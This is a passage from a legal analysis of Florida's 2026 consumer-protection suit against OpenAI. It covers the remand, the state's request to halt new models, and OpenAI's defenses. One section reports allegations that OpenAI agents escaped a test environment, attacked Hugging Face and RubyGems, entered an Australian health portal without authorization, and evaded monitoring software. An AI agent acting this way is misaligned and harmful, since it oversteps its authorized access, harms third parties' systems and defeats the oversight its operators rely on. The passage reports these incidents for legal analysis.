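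OpenAI almost certainly can't appeal the remand. Federal law bars appeals courts from reviewing a remand for lack of jurisdiction, even if the judge was wrong. Congress made exceptions for some civil rights cases and for defendants who say they were acting for a federal officer. Snap made the federal officer argument, but OpenAI relied on COPPA.

OpenAI could try to move the case to federal court again if Florida gave it new grounds, for instance by adding a claim under COPPA itself. Florida has little reason to do that. Its September request for a temporary injunction asks the court to stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*), but the state had already sought a similar order in June under Florida law.

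### What the summer cost Florida

The case was in federal court for at most ten weeks. The judge in Highlands County couldn't act on it during that time, so the state lost most of a summer when it might have begun demanding OpenAI's internal documents.

Florida's dispute with Snap over the same issue lasted more than a year. If Cannon had kept the OpenAI case, the state might have faced a similar wait.

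But Florida would have had a quicker way out of federal court. In January 2025, the Supreme Court ruled in *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger* that a plaintiff can return a case to state court by dropping the federal parts of the complaint. Florida could have withdrawn Count IV and taken the other nine counts back to Highlands County. It would have lost its main claim about young children's data but kept its claims about suicides, violence and advertising.

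The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Florida's request for a temporary injunction. The state could have asked for one in June, before OpenAI moved the case, but didn't. It asked on September 28, relying partly on the Hugging Face attack in July, which happened after it sued.

Cannon's ruling may also help other states. The eight that sued OpenAI in October also accuse it of collecting children's data, so OpenAI could try to move their cases to federal court too. Her ruling doesn't bind judges elsewhere, but the states' lawyers can cite it as a recent decision involving the same company and the same federal law.

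## September 2026 onward: the request to halt new models

On September 28, 2026, within weeks of the case's return to Highlands County, Florida asked the court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and Altman. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) described it as an emergency request, as Walker and Lotz did before correcting their article. A Florida judge can grant an emergency order without hearing from the other side, but normally grants a temporary injunction after a hearing at which both sides can present evidence.

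### The six orders

Florida is seeking six orders, which the table compares with the requests in its June complaint. The halt to new models and the exclusion of all minors go furthest beyond the June requests.

| Order sought in September | Closest request or allegation in June |
|---|---|
| Develop no new models without independent safety guardrails | No such request, though the state alleged that OpenAI tested ChatGPT too little |
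| Keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT | Allegation that offering it to children without a parent's consent is unfair |
| Collect no data from children under 13 without a parent's consent and other safeguards | Request for a similar permanent order |
| Stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy | Request for a permanent order against misrepresenting its risks |
| Limit ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of "I" | Allegation that its human-like language is deceptive |
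| Stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged | Allegation that features encouraging compulsive use are unfair |

Reporters described the first order in different ways. Law360 referred to "third-party guardrails", while SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (2026) referred to approved third-party protections. These descriptions leave open whether an outside body would design the safeguards, run them, or only approve what OpenAI builds. Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe what it forbids in reasonable detail, so the judge would have to specify that body's role and decide who it should be.

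The judge would also have to decide what counts as a new model. If every update did, the order could delay safety improvements such as OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5, which improved the model's answers to test messages about suicide.

Keeping minors off ChatGPT would make mistakes about age more serious. OpenAI's software now gives suspected minors a more restricted version, but under Florida's order they would lose access altogether. So would adults who were mistaken for minors and couldn't or wouldn't prove their age.

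The limits on ChatGPT's manner would be easier to adopt. OpenAI could include a rule against saying "I" in the instructions the model receives with every conversation. That might not reduce emotional dependence much, because the Drexel researchers found that people grieved for companions they knew were artificial. The order against prolonging conversations would need an exception for safety. An offer to continue may serve only to keep someone typing, but asking a distressed person whether they are in danger also prolongs the conversation.

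### From ChatGPT's answers to uncontrolled agents

In June, Florida's case was almost entirely about what ChatGPT told its users and what OpenAI told its customers. The state mentioned human extinction as one of ChatGPT's dangers, but did little with the idea. By September, it was also arguing that OpenAI could not control its own AI agents. Its lawyers cited four main examples, according to Stan:

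- In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models.
- OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language.
- OpenAI's agents tried to hack US government websites.
- An OpenAI agent gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program.

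OpenAI's statements support at least part of this. Walker and Lotz reported that the company has said its models bypassed safety restraints while completing tasks, including in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri didn't dispute any of the four incidents in his September 28 statement to reporters, but that doesn't confirm Florida's version of them.

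WPTV reported that the AI systems had "infiltrated government websites", sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge. The word "infiltrated" could mislead readers about the American sites, where Walker and Lotz reported only attempts. The agent did get into the Australian portal without authorization. The allegation that OpenAI sometimes didn't know is more serious, because a company can't stop an agent if it doesn't know what the agent is doing.

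Florida also cited an Axios report, published two days before the motion, that OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents. In some, agents created message boards; in others, they evaded the software that monitored them. Most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm, so the total is better evidence that the companies have trouble controlling their agents than that the agents have hurt many people. It also doesn't show how many of the incidents involved OpenAI's agents.

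No report connects any of the four named incidents to a victim in Florida. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test OpenAI was running itself, with no customer using ChatGPT. Florida can use the attack to argue that a company unable to contain its agents should not be the sole judge of whether its next model is safe, but it is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT gives dangerous answers to teenagers.

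To support the request, the state's lawyers quoted a researcher's reaction to testing ChatGPT: "Oh my Lord, there are no guardrails." The researcher, the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, was describing the group's 2025 test of an older version. A new test of the current version would have been much more useful for an order meant to prevent future harm.

OpenAI had just taken two steps that could help either side. On Friday, September 25, it announced that it had paused training its most capable models until it was confident it had better safeguards. The following Monday, the day Florida filed its motion, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing, according to SiliconANGLE. The state can treat these decisions as an admission that the technology is dangerous. OpenAI can answer that its own checks worked,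 which is some evidence against Uthmeier's claim that it can't regulate itself, although those checks had not prevented the earlier attacks.

### Altman's support for a slowdown

Florida's lawyers argue that OpenAI has in effect already agreed to be restrained. In September, Altman publicly backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a slowdown in AI development. The state told the court that defendants rarely endorse an injunction against themselves, and wrote, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." The line alludes to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so he can hear the Sirens' song without going to them.

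In a video, Uthmeier challenged Altman to support the state's request if he really wanted a slowdown, Walker and Lotz reported. But Altman could sincerely want a slowdown for everyone and still oppose one for OpenAI alone. If only OpenAI stopped, its competitors could keep building more powerful models and take its customers, and the public might not be much safer. A rule for every company would reduce the risk more and leave OpenAI's competitive position roughly unchanged.

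The economist Thomas Schelling described the same problem in 1973, using the example of hockey helmets. A player who was the only one wearing a helmet might give up a slight advantage, so players could skate without helmets and still favor a rule requiring everyone to wear one. Pusateri made a similar distinction when he said OpenAI wanted policies for the whole industry.

The state's best reply is that OpenAI had just paused training without waiting for its competitors, so it could evidently stop alone, at least for a while. However, OpenAI chose which models to pause and can decide when to resume, while the injunction would give an outsider a say in that decision. Florida could argue that this is why the order is necessary, since a voluntary pause protects the public only as long as OpenAI chooses to continue it. Courts generally don't deny an injunction just because the defendant has voluntarily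 stopped the conduct.

Even so, Altman's statement isn't legal consent to an injunction. Defendants give that by agreeing to the injunction's terms in court, and Altman had supported a policy, not these six orders. He also didn't admit that OpenAI had deceived anyone in Florida. The state can still use his statement as evidence that he considers the risks serious and a slowdown possible.

Florida's choice of defendant also weakens the comparison with an industry-wide slowdown. The Axios report covered Anthropic's incidents as well as OpenAI's, but Florida does not appear to have sued Anthropic. A state doesn't have to sue every company at once, but if the danger comes from competition among several companies, stopping one is a partial remedy at best.

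### Florida's test for a temporary injunction

A party that wants a temporary injunction in Florida usually has to show four things:

- It is substantially likely to win the case.
- It will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order.
- Money or another ordinary legal remedy would not be adequate.
- The order would serve the public interest.

FDUTPA authorizes the attorney general to seek an injunction against anyone who has violated, is violating or is likely to violate the act. When a statute gives a public agency that power, Florida courts generally don't make the agency prove irreparable harm, because they assume the legislature considered the conduct harmful enough to stop. Florida would still have to show that it will probably win.

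A federal judge refused Uthmeier's 2025 request for an injunction against Snap because it did not meet that requirement, Bloomberg Government reported. An appeals court later threw out the refusal, but in that case Florida had a statute that set specific age limits, and it has no such statute for ChatGPT.

The state also needs evidence, which its complaint alone doesn't provide. Its lawyers made most of their allegations "upon information and belief", so they would need sworn statements, documents or live witnesses to support them. OpenAI could object to news stories about the agents as hearsay, but it mostly couldn't raise that objection to its own public statements.

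On the current evidence, Florida's request about advertising seems the most likely to succeed. A judge could forbid OpenAI to call its protections for teenagers "always-on" and leave the chatbot itself unrestricted. Uthmeier's broader demand that OpenAI stop calling ChatGPT "safe, accurate or reliable" is harder to grant, because those words might be true of some uses and false of others. OpenAI would also raise free-speech objections to any order governing what it or ChatGPT may say.

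The order on young children's data has a firm basis in existing law, but Florida would first have to show that OpenAI probably knew it was collecting data from particular children under 13. Judges also dislike injunctions that just tell a defendant to obey the law. A more specific order might require OpenAI to stop collecting data from an account and seek a parent's consent whenever the user says they are under 13.

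Excluding every minor is harder to justify before trial, because a temporary injunction usually preserves the existing situation until the court decides the case. Removing all of Florida's teenagers from ChatGPT would change that situation immediately, even for those who use it only for schoolwork. New Mexico obtained a milder restriction, a monthly time limit for minors on Meta's platforms, only after a trial.

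A halt to new models would be even more disruptive, and OpenAI might be unable to recover its losses if the order later proved wrong. Private parties normally have to post a bond to cover such losses, but a Florida judge can excuse the state from this requirement.

### Whether the halt fits the complaint

FDUTPA covers practices in "trade or commerce", which it defines in terms of advertising, offering, providing and distributing goods or services. Releasing a model to customers clearly fits that definition, but it's unclear whether training a model that nobody outside OpenAI can use does.

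Florida could answer that OpenAI develops models in order to sell them, and that the act lets courts prevent future violations as well as punish past ones. The state could also rely on the court's power under the act to impose "reasonable restrictions" on a company's future activities, though that power is easier to apply to a fraudulent business that might start again under another name than to a company whose next model might be safer than the one on sale.

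A 1945 US Supreme Court decision shows the other difficulty. The federal government had accused De Beers and other companies of conspiring to control the diamond trade, and a lower court had barred them from removing property from the United States while the case was pending. The Supreme Court reversed that order because it dealt with matters outside the lawsuit and granted a kind of relief the government could not win at the end of the case. A Florida judge isn't bound by this federal rule on temporary injunctions but could find the reasoning persuasive.

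OpenAI could make the same objection here. The June complaint concerns a chatbot already on the market, and none of its ten counts is about agents attacking other organizations' computers. In June, Florida asked for a permanent order against the practices that violate FDUTPA or the nuisance laws, which it alleges include inadequate testing. That gives the state an argument for better testing before OpenAI releases a model in Florida, but only a weak argument for stopping development altogether.

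Florida could try to add the agent incidents to its complaint, though there is no report that it has. The new allegations would fit best under public nuisance, since California's attorney general used that theory when he sued over OpenAI's testing in November. Florida would still need to explain how an attack on a platform such as Hugging Face interfered with the rights of people in Florida.

### An order from Florida for work in California

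A Florida judge may be able to restrict OpenAI's development work even though the company is based in San Francisco. Courts can order defendants under their jurisdiction to act, or stop acting, in other places. The US Supreme Court approved that power in 1810, in a case brought in Kentucky over land in Ohio.

The harder issue is which claims a Florida court can hear. Because the OpenAI entities are based elsewhere, Florida's courts can generally hear only claims against them that relate to their dealings with the state. The Florida Attorney General's Office can support its claims about advertising, unsafe answers and children's data by pointing to ChatGPT's users in Florida. OpenAI's tests in California, and attacks by its agents on computers elsewhere, have a much weaker connection to the state. Altman can object to being sued in Florida at all.

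The US Constitution also limits how far one state can regulate business in another. In 1996, the Supreme Court overturned a $2 million award against BMW for selling a repainted car as new. One reason was that Alabama could not punish BMW to change its lawful conduct in other states. Training an AI model is generally lawful in California, although the state's attorney general is challenging some of OpenAI's testing.

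States have more freedom to set conditions on what companies sell within their borders. In 2023, the Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even if the farm is in another state. Florida's request would be easier to defend if it took the same approach and barred OpenAI from offering new models in Florida until an independent body had approved their safeguards. OpenAI could continue its research in California, though the order might influence what it built there.

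OpenAI could also respond to a narrower order by withholding new models from Florida. The pornography site Pornhub blocked users in the state in January 2025 rather than comply with Florida's age-check law. With ChatGPT, Floridians could end up using an older model while people elsewhere received a newer one. This would protect Floridians only if the older model were safer.

A Florida judge could enforce an order against OpenAI through contempt sanctions such as fines. California's courts probably wouldn't have to help enforce a temporary order, because the constitutional duty to honor other states' judgments generally applies only to final judgments.

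### The state-court docket since September

As of early December 2026, there is no report that the Highlands County court has held a hearing on the motion, ruled on it or set a trial date. OpenAI may have filed a written opposition, but none has been reported. Its main public response to the request is Pusateri's statement on September 28.

The motion has been pending for almost ten weeks. Florida waited almost four months after suing before it filed the motion, although the case spent part of that time in federal court. OpenAI could use this history to argue that the dangers to ChatGPT's users were not urgent. That argument would be weaker against the allegations about agents, since the Hugging Face attack happened in July and Florida filed the motion two days after the Axios report.

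Either side could appeal a ruling on the injunction without waiting for a trial. The appeal would go to Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal.

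## October 2026: OpenAI's defenses

OpenAI has made its fullest defense in Florida in the private suits over the shooting at Florida State University. In October 2026, it asked a federal court to dismiss three of those suits. It argued that it isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information from a chatbot, and that ChatGPT isn't a product, Law360 reported. In an earlier motion against one woman's suit, it said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

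At least five people have now sued over the shooting, and no report identifies the three suits in the October motion. Vandana Joshi sued in May, and the *Elizabeth Mall complaint* (2026) and the *Madison Askins complaint* (2026) followed on July 14. Both complaints name Sam Altman and open with Uthmeier's remark about charging ChatGPT with murder. Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*), and another injured woman sued in October.

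As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has not made these arguments in the state's own case. It has argued only about which court should hear the case, and it lost that argument in September, Mealey's reported. No report mentions a motion to dismiss in Highlands County. OpenAI will probably file one and argue that ChatGPT is not a product, that it isn't responsible for other people's crimes, and that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers. It is less certain to rely on Section 230.

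OpenAI could also ask the Florida judge to defer to other courts. Kang (2026) reports in *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed* that in March 2026 the company tried to end a suit by the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself, arguing that his mother's estate had already filed a similar one. That argument would be weak against Florida, because only the state can collect its civil penalties.

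### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important ruling on these defenses under Florida law comes from a case against a different company. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had long conversations on Character.AI with a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In his last messages he asked what she would say if he came home right away, and the chatbot urged him to. He then killed himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which she said had contributed technology.

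On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. Rinkerman sets out her main conclusions:

- Character.AI was a product as far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not as far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it.
- The company had a duty of care, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that it was able to control.
- Garcia could claim a failure to warn, since she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger.
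- She could sue under FDUTPA because some characters insisted they were real people and others carried labels such as "Psychologist".
- Google could be liable as the maker of a component and for helping Character Technologies distribute a defective product.
- Garcia could not sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because the alleged misconduct was directed at her son rather than at her.

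Conway also let Garcia seek compensation for the value of her son's personal data. Conway wasn't ready to say that access to the app had been adequate compensation for it. Her ruling supports Florida's argument that free users give their data in exchange for ChatGPT.

The FDUTPA ruling helps Florida less than it appears to, because it involved a chatbot that insisted it was a real person. That is a false statement of fact, and a clearer deception than ChatGPT's use of "I".

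On free speech, the defendants compared talking to their chatbots to interacting with the computer-controlled characters in a video game, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. In a passage quoted by Futurism, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech." (An LLM is a large language model.)

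Conway left open whether chatbots have First Amendment protection, although news headlines suggested she had ruled that they don't. The defendants asked for permission to appeal immediately, and the free-speech group FIRE supported them in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Conway refused in July 2025. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed her reasoning or a jury had heard the evidence. The terms are largely undisclosed but include new safety features for users under 18.

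### Whether ChatGPT is a product

Courts have generally refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court in California held that the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* wasn't strictly liable to two people who had relied on the book, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court was partly concerned that such liability might lead writers and publishers to say much less. Similarly, a Florida appeals court held in 1977 that a bookseller did not guarantee the safety of a cookbook's recipes.

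OpenAI can compare ChatGPT's answers to those books. It can also argue that ChatGPT is a service, because people use it on OpenAI's computers and never own a copy. Strict liability traditionally covers goods rather than services.

The mushroom decision also contains the best reply. The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as they would use a compass. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether two drugs are safe together uses it in much the same way. In May 2026, while defending itself against claims that ChatGPT had practiced law without a license, OpenAI told a federal judge in Chicago that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts likely outputs, not a person, according to Mealey's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Is A Tool* (2026). Florida's lawyers will quote the word "tool," although the two positions don't flatly contradict each other,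 since a tool can still be a service.

Conway's distinction between an app and the ideas in it would divide Florida's allegations into two groups. The missing age checks, the default memory feature and the lack of any alert to a human concern the app's design. ChatGPT's suggestion that Adam Raine keep his plan hidden is expression. Sycophancy is harder to classify. Each flattering answer is made of words, but the tendency to flatter comes from training and appears in conversations about mathematics as well as suicide. Florida can reasonably call that tendency a design choice, because OpenAI can measure and change it without banning any topic or opinion.

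Even if it succeeded, this defense would defeat only Counts VII and VIII, the two strict-liability claims, because no other count requires a product. A company can perform a service negligently, and FDUTPA explicitly covers services.

### Other people's crimes

OpenAI also argues that it isn't responsible for what Phoenix Ikner chose to do. Under Florida law, however, another person's crime breaks the chain of causation only if the defendant couldn't reasonably have foreseen it.

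The Florida Supreme Court has twice allowed claims against companies for injuries that someone else inflicted. In 1977 it let an injured driver sue the rental company Avis, which had allegedly left a car with its keys in the ignition in an area known for car theft. A thief took the car and crashed it. In 1997 the court allowed a claim against Kmart for selling a rifle to an intoxicated man, who then shot his former girlfriend. Joshi has made the same type of claim, called negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it.

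The Kmart clerk dealt with the buyer in person. OpenAI's software had months of Ikner's messages, but in the published ones he never says he plans to shoot anyone. OpenAI's claim that it could not have known his plan is therefore fairly strong if it means that no employee knew, but weaker if the standard is what a reasonably careful company would have designed its software to detect. A judge may leave that question for a jury.

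OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn applies to only part of the victims' case. People generally have no duty to stop a stranger from committing a crime, so OpenAI can say it wasn't obliged to call the police. But the victims also complain about what ChatGPT did, such as telling Ikner when the student union was busiest. Florida courts are much more willing to impose a duty on a company whose own conduct adds to a danger.

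On December 7, 2026, OpenAI made the same argument about the February school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. It told a federal court that it did not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relied on a TechCrunch report. OpenAI was alluding to a 1976 California decision that required therapists to protect people their patients threaten. In 1991, a Florida appeals court declined to impose such a duty even on a psychiatrist.

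OpenAI added that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those numbers make it hard to argue that ChatGPT encouraged her throughout. They also suggest that OpenAI's systems repeatedly detected something alarming, and the company had banned her account eight months before the attack. Foreseeability is therefore a bigger problem for OpenAI in this case than in the Florida State suits. A few days before OpenAI filed its motion, a federal judge refused to seal the attacker's conversations completely, so the public may be able to read at least some of them.

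OpenAI can also cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued Twitter for letting the group use its platform. The US Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the company, which had treated the group like any other user. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) notes that the justices considered Twitter's algorithm passive and "agnostic" about what it delivered. OpenAI likewise offers ChatGPT to everyone on the same terms. But Twitter passed along messages the group had written, while ChatGPT itself wrote the answers Ikner received about guns and his campus.

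Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that Uthmeier's proposed law on chatbots and crime would include outside monitors and payments to victims. The proposal gives OpenAI a small additional argument that existing law doesn't make it liable. The state can answer that legislators often add penalties for conduct that is already unlawful.

This defense matters most for the allegations about the two Florida universities. It does not apply to the suicides and the overdose, which involved no other person's crime.

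### Free speech

The US Supreme Court held in 1964 that the First Amendment limits damages awards under state law, because they can restrict speech just as criminal penalties can. OpenAI could therefore raise a First Amendment objection to most of Florida's claims about ChatGPT's answers. It seems to have made a similar objection in Joshi's case, since Law360 reported that she told the court OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct.

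A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so OpenAI has to say whose speech rights are at stake. It could claim the answers as its own speech, since it trains the model and writes rules for its behavior. Or it could rely on its users' right to receive information, as Character.AI did. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send in a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The justices relied on the recipients' rights, so it didn't matter whether a foreign government had any.

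Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred every private injury claim against it because listeners have a right to hear speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. That argument goes too far because the right covers only protected speech, which excludes fraud, threats and some kinds of help with a crime.

The usual test for speech advocating violence comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for a speech at a rally. A state can punish such speech only if the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. ChatGPT's published answers to Ikner plainly don't meet that standard, because they don't advocate anything. A federal judge in Miami relied on similar principles in 1979, when he dismissed a suit in which a teenage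 murderer and his parents blamed television networks for making him violent.

But *Brandenburg* concerns persuasion, and Florida objects mainly to practical help. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual the killer had followed in detail. The court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect instructions meant to assist a murder. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI will not make a similar concession, and the precedent is much less useful to Florida without intent.

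In 2014, Minnesota's highest court ruled in the case of a former nurse who had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. The court struck down the parts of a state law that banned encouraging or advising suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting it, even by words alone. If a Florida judge applied that reasoning to the case of Adam Raine, Florida would do better to stress ChatGPT's practical help, such as information about methods, than its gloomy or romantic remarks about death.

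*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is a more serious obstacle to Florida's claims about minors. The Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, holding that games are protected speech and that children have free-speech rights. It also found California's research inadequate, because the studies showed at best a correlation between violent games and small effects. Much of Florida's research on chatbots has the same weakness. The state can answer that a game shows everyone the same story, while ChatGPT responds to what a particular child says about his life and may discourage him from getting help.

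The third major precedent, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), involved a Florida law restricting how social media platforms moderate posts, which Uthmeier's predecessor, Ashley Moody, had defended. A majority of the justices reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges other people's posts. OpenAI's written rules for its models involve similar choices. However, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the same protection applies when an AI system, rather than a person, decides what counts as objectionable.

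Her question is awkward for OpenAI because the company has described ChatGPT's extreme flattery in April 2025 as a mistake. A newspaper editor can defend an offensive article as an editorial decision, but OpenAI would have trouble defending the flattery as its own expression after saying it never meant ChatGPT to behave that way.

The Supreme Court has held since 1980 that commercial speech, such as advertising, gets less First Amendment protection than political or artistic speech, and none if it is misleading. If Florida proves that OpenAI's promise of "always-on" protections for teenagers misled parents, OpenAI can't defend that promise as free speech. OpenAI can still object to an order so broad that it also bans true statements about safety.

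The constitutional problem would be worse for some of the orders Florida requested in September. Forbidding ChatGPT to use "I" would control the wording of millions of harmless answers. Requiring a notice that users are talking to a machine would be easier to defend, because courts often allow governments to require short factual disclosures in commerce.

### Section 230

Section 230 is a federal statute, so it would override Florida's claims wherever it applied. Courts usually divide the defense into three elements:

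- The defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service".
- The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information.
- The information came from "another information content provider".

OpenAI probably satisfies the first element, because the definition covers almost any service that many people reach through a central computer. Whether the second is met depends on the claim. Florida treats OpenAI as a speaker when it blames a death on ChatGPT's answer, but not when it accuses the company of collecting a child's data without consent.

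Most of the dispute would concern the third element. Congress defined an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information. A Facebook user who writes a defamatory post is such a provider, so someone can sue the user but not Facebook. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT is itself the speaker, which suggests that OpenAI has no protection. Lawfare drew the same contrast for the social network X, which can claim Section 230 for a user's post but is in a more complicated position when its own chatbot, Grok, produces the content.

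OpenAI could make two arguments that the information comes from someone else. One is that ChatGPT learned everything it knows from text that other people wrote. But usually nobody else wrote the sentences in its answers. No author of the training text told Adam Raine to make his conversation with ChatGPT the first place where someone really saw him. The argument is stronger when ChatGPT searches the web and quotes a page exactly.

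The other argument is that the user supplies the information by writing the prompt. Jess Miers, a law professor, told Reason that it's hard to justify blaming a company that took reasonable precautions if a user deliberately got around them. But Ikner didn't need any tricks, because ChatGPT answered his ordinary questions. Eric Goldman, another law professor, has suggested that courts might treat the user and the model as co-creators. That might be a fair way to share blame, but it doesn't fit the statute well, because a company responsible "in part" for creating information is also a content provider and would lose the protection.

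OpenAI has been cautious about using Section 230 as a defense. It reportedly included the statute in its November 2025 answer to Adam Raine's parents, but defendants often list every possible defense in an answer so they don't lose the right to use them later. It didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked a Georgia court to dismiss a radio host's defamation suit, and Law360's accounts of the Florida State motions don't mention it. Character.AI didn't claim it in Garcia's case either. An expert told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI was in effect recognizing that the defense probably wasn't valid for chatbots.

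No court had extended Section 230 to a generative model's output by February 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*. Its author has an interest in that conclusion because his law firm represents a man suing Google over a chatbot's false statements. But later rulings point the same way. In March, a federal judge in northern California let a suit over advertisements continue because Meta's generative AI tools may have helped create them. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter considered the ruling a warning that courts may treat such output as the platform's own work. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) also says courts are increasingly reluctant to apply the law to generative AI at the dismissal stage.

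A Massachusetts case against Meta is closer to Florida's, although it doesn't involve a chatbot. The state sued under consumer-protection and nuisance law, and its highest court ruled unanimously in 2026 that Section 230 did not bar the claims. The ruling, reprinted in Meta's *Appendix to Extension Application* (2026), covers both the design of Instagram and Meta's own statements about safety. Eric Goldman, a frequent defender of Section 230, criticized the judges in his blog post *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) for interpreting the statute almost from scratch after more than a thousand earlier cases. Even if he is right, Florida's advertising claims don't depend on the more disputed part of the ruling, because OpenAI wrote its own advertisements and no other content provider is involved.

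The main precedent in Florida favors online companies. In 2001 the Florida Supreme Court ruled, four to three, that Section 230 protected America Online from a lawsuit by a mother who sued because a man had used its chat rooms to advertise videos of her son's abuse. A judge in Highlands County has to follow that decision, but it concerned a company that had only carried another person's messages.

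OpenAI also risks undermining its free-speech defense if it relies on Section 230. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia considered the case of a 10-year-old girl who died after trying a dangerous challenge that TikTok had recommended to her. Drawing on *Moody*, the judges reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 didn't protect them. The decision doesn't bind Florida's courts, and defendants may make inconsistent arguments. But the more firmly OpenAI claims ChatGPT's answers as its own expression, the harder it is to argue that someone else provided them.

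### Defamation suits over chatbots

Two defamation cases suggest that judges may not need a special legal theory for AI to decide these disputes. OpenAI won the Georgia radio host's case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), under ordinary defamation law, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings that it can make mistakes, according to Quinn Emanuel.

In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue his suit against Google, whose Bard chatbot had allegedly linked him to sexual assaults and a white supremacist. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported that Judge Meghan Adams called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but relied on established precedents. She postponed the novel questions until the two sides had exchanged evidence.

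These rulings help Florida argue against the idea that nobody is responsible for what a chatbot writes, but they don't help it prove its own claims. A defamatory statement harms someone's reputation directly, while an answer to a suicidal person or a gunman does harm only through what that person does next.

### How the defenses affect the ten counts

The table shows estimates of how much of each count OpenAI would defeat if the judge accepted a particular defense. The estimates don't account for how likely the judge is to accept it.

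| Counts | Not a product | Someone else's crime | Free speech | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and II: unfair and unconscionable practices | None | Some | Some | Some |
| III and IX: deception and fraud | None | None | Little | None |
| IV: children's data | None | None | None | None |
| V and VI: negligence and gross negligence | None | Some | Most | Most |
| VII: defective design | All | Some | Most | Most |
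| VIII: failure to warn | All | Some | Some | Some |
| X: public nuisance | None | Some | Most | Most |

Even if OpenAI won all four arguments, it would still have to answer the claims about advertising and children's data. Those claims have other weaknesses, but they could support civil penalties. OpenAI would gain most by removing the deaths from the case, since they account for much of the case's emotional force and nearly all of the serious injuries.

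If OpenAI loses a motion to dismiss in Highlands County, it probably can't appeal right away. Florida allows early appeals only from certain kinds of rulings, which don't normally include a refusal to dismiss on free-speech or Section 230 grounds. But Altman could immediately appeal a ruling that the court has jurisdiction over him.

In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states likewise held that Meta could not immediately appeal the denial of a Section 230 defense. *Section 230*, by Masnick and Beadon, includes Mike Masnick's objection that the law's main benefit was to end bad cases as early as possible. The digital-rights group EFF warned in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that the ruling would hurt smaller services more than Meta, which can afford to keep litigating. OpenAI can afford it too, but a long case would give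 Florida time to demand the internal documents the state lacks.

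## Whether Washington can stop Florida

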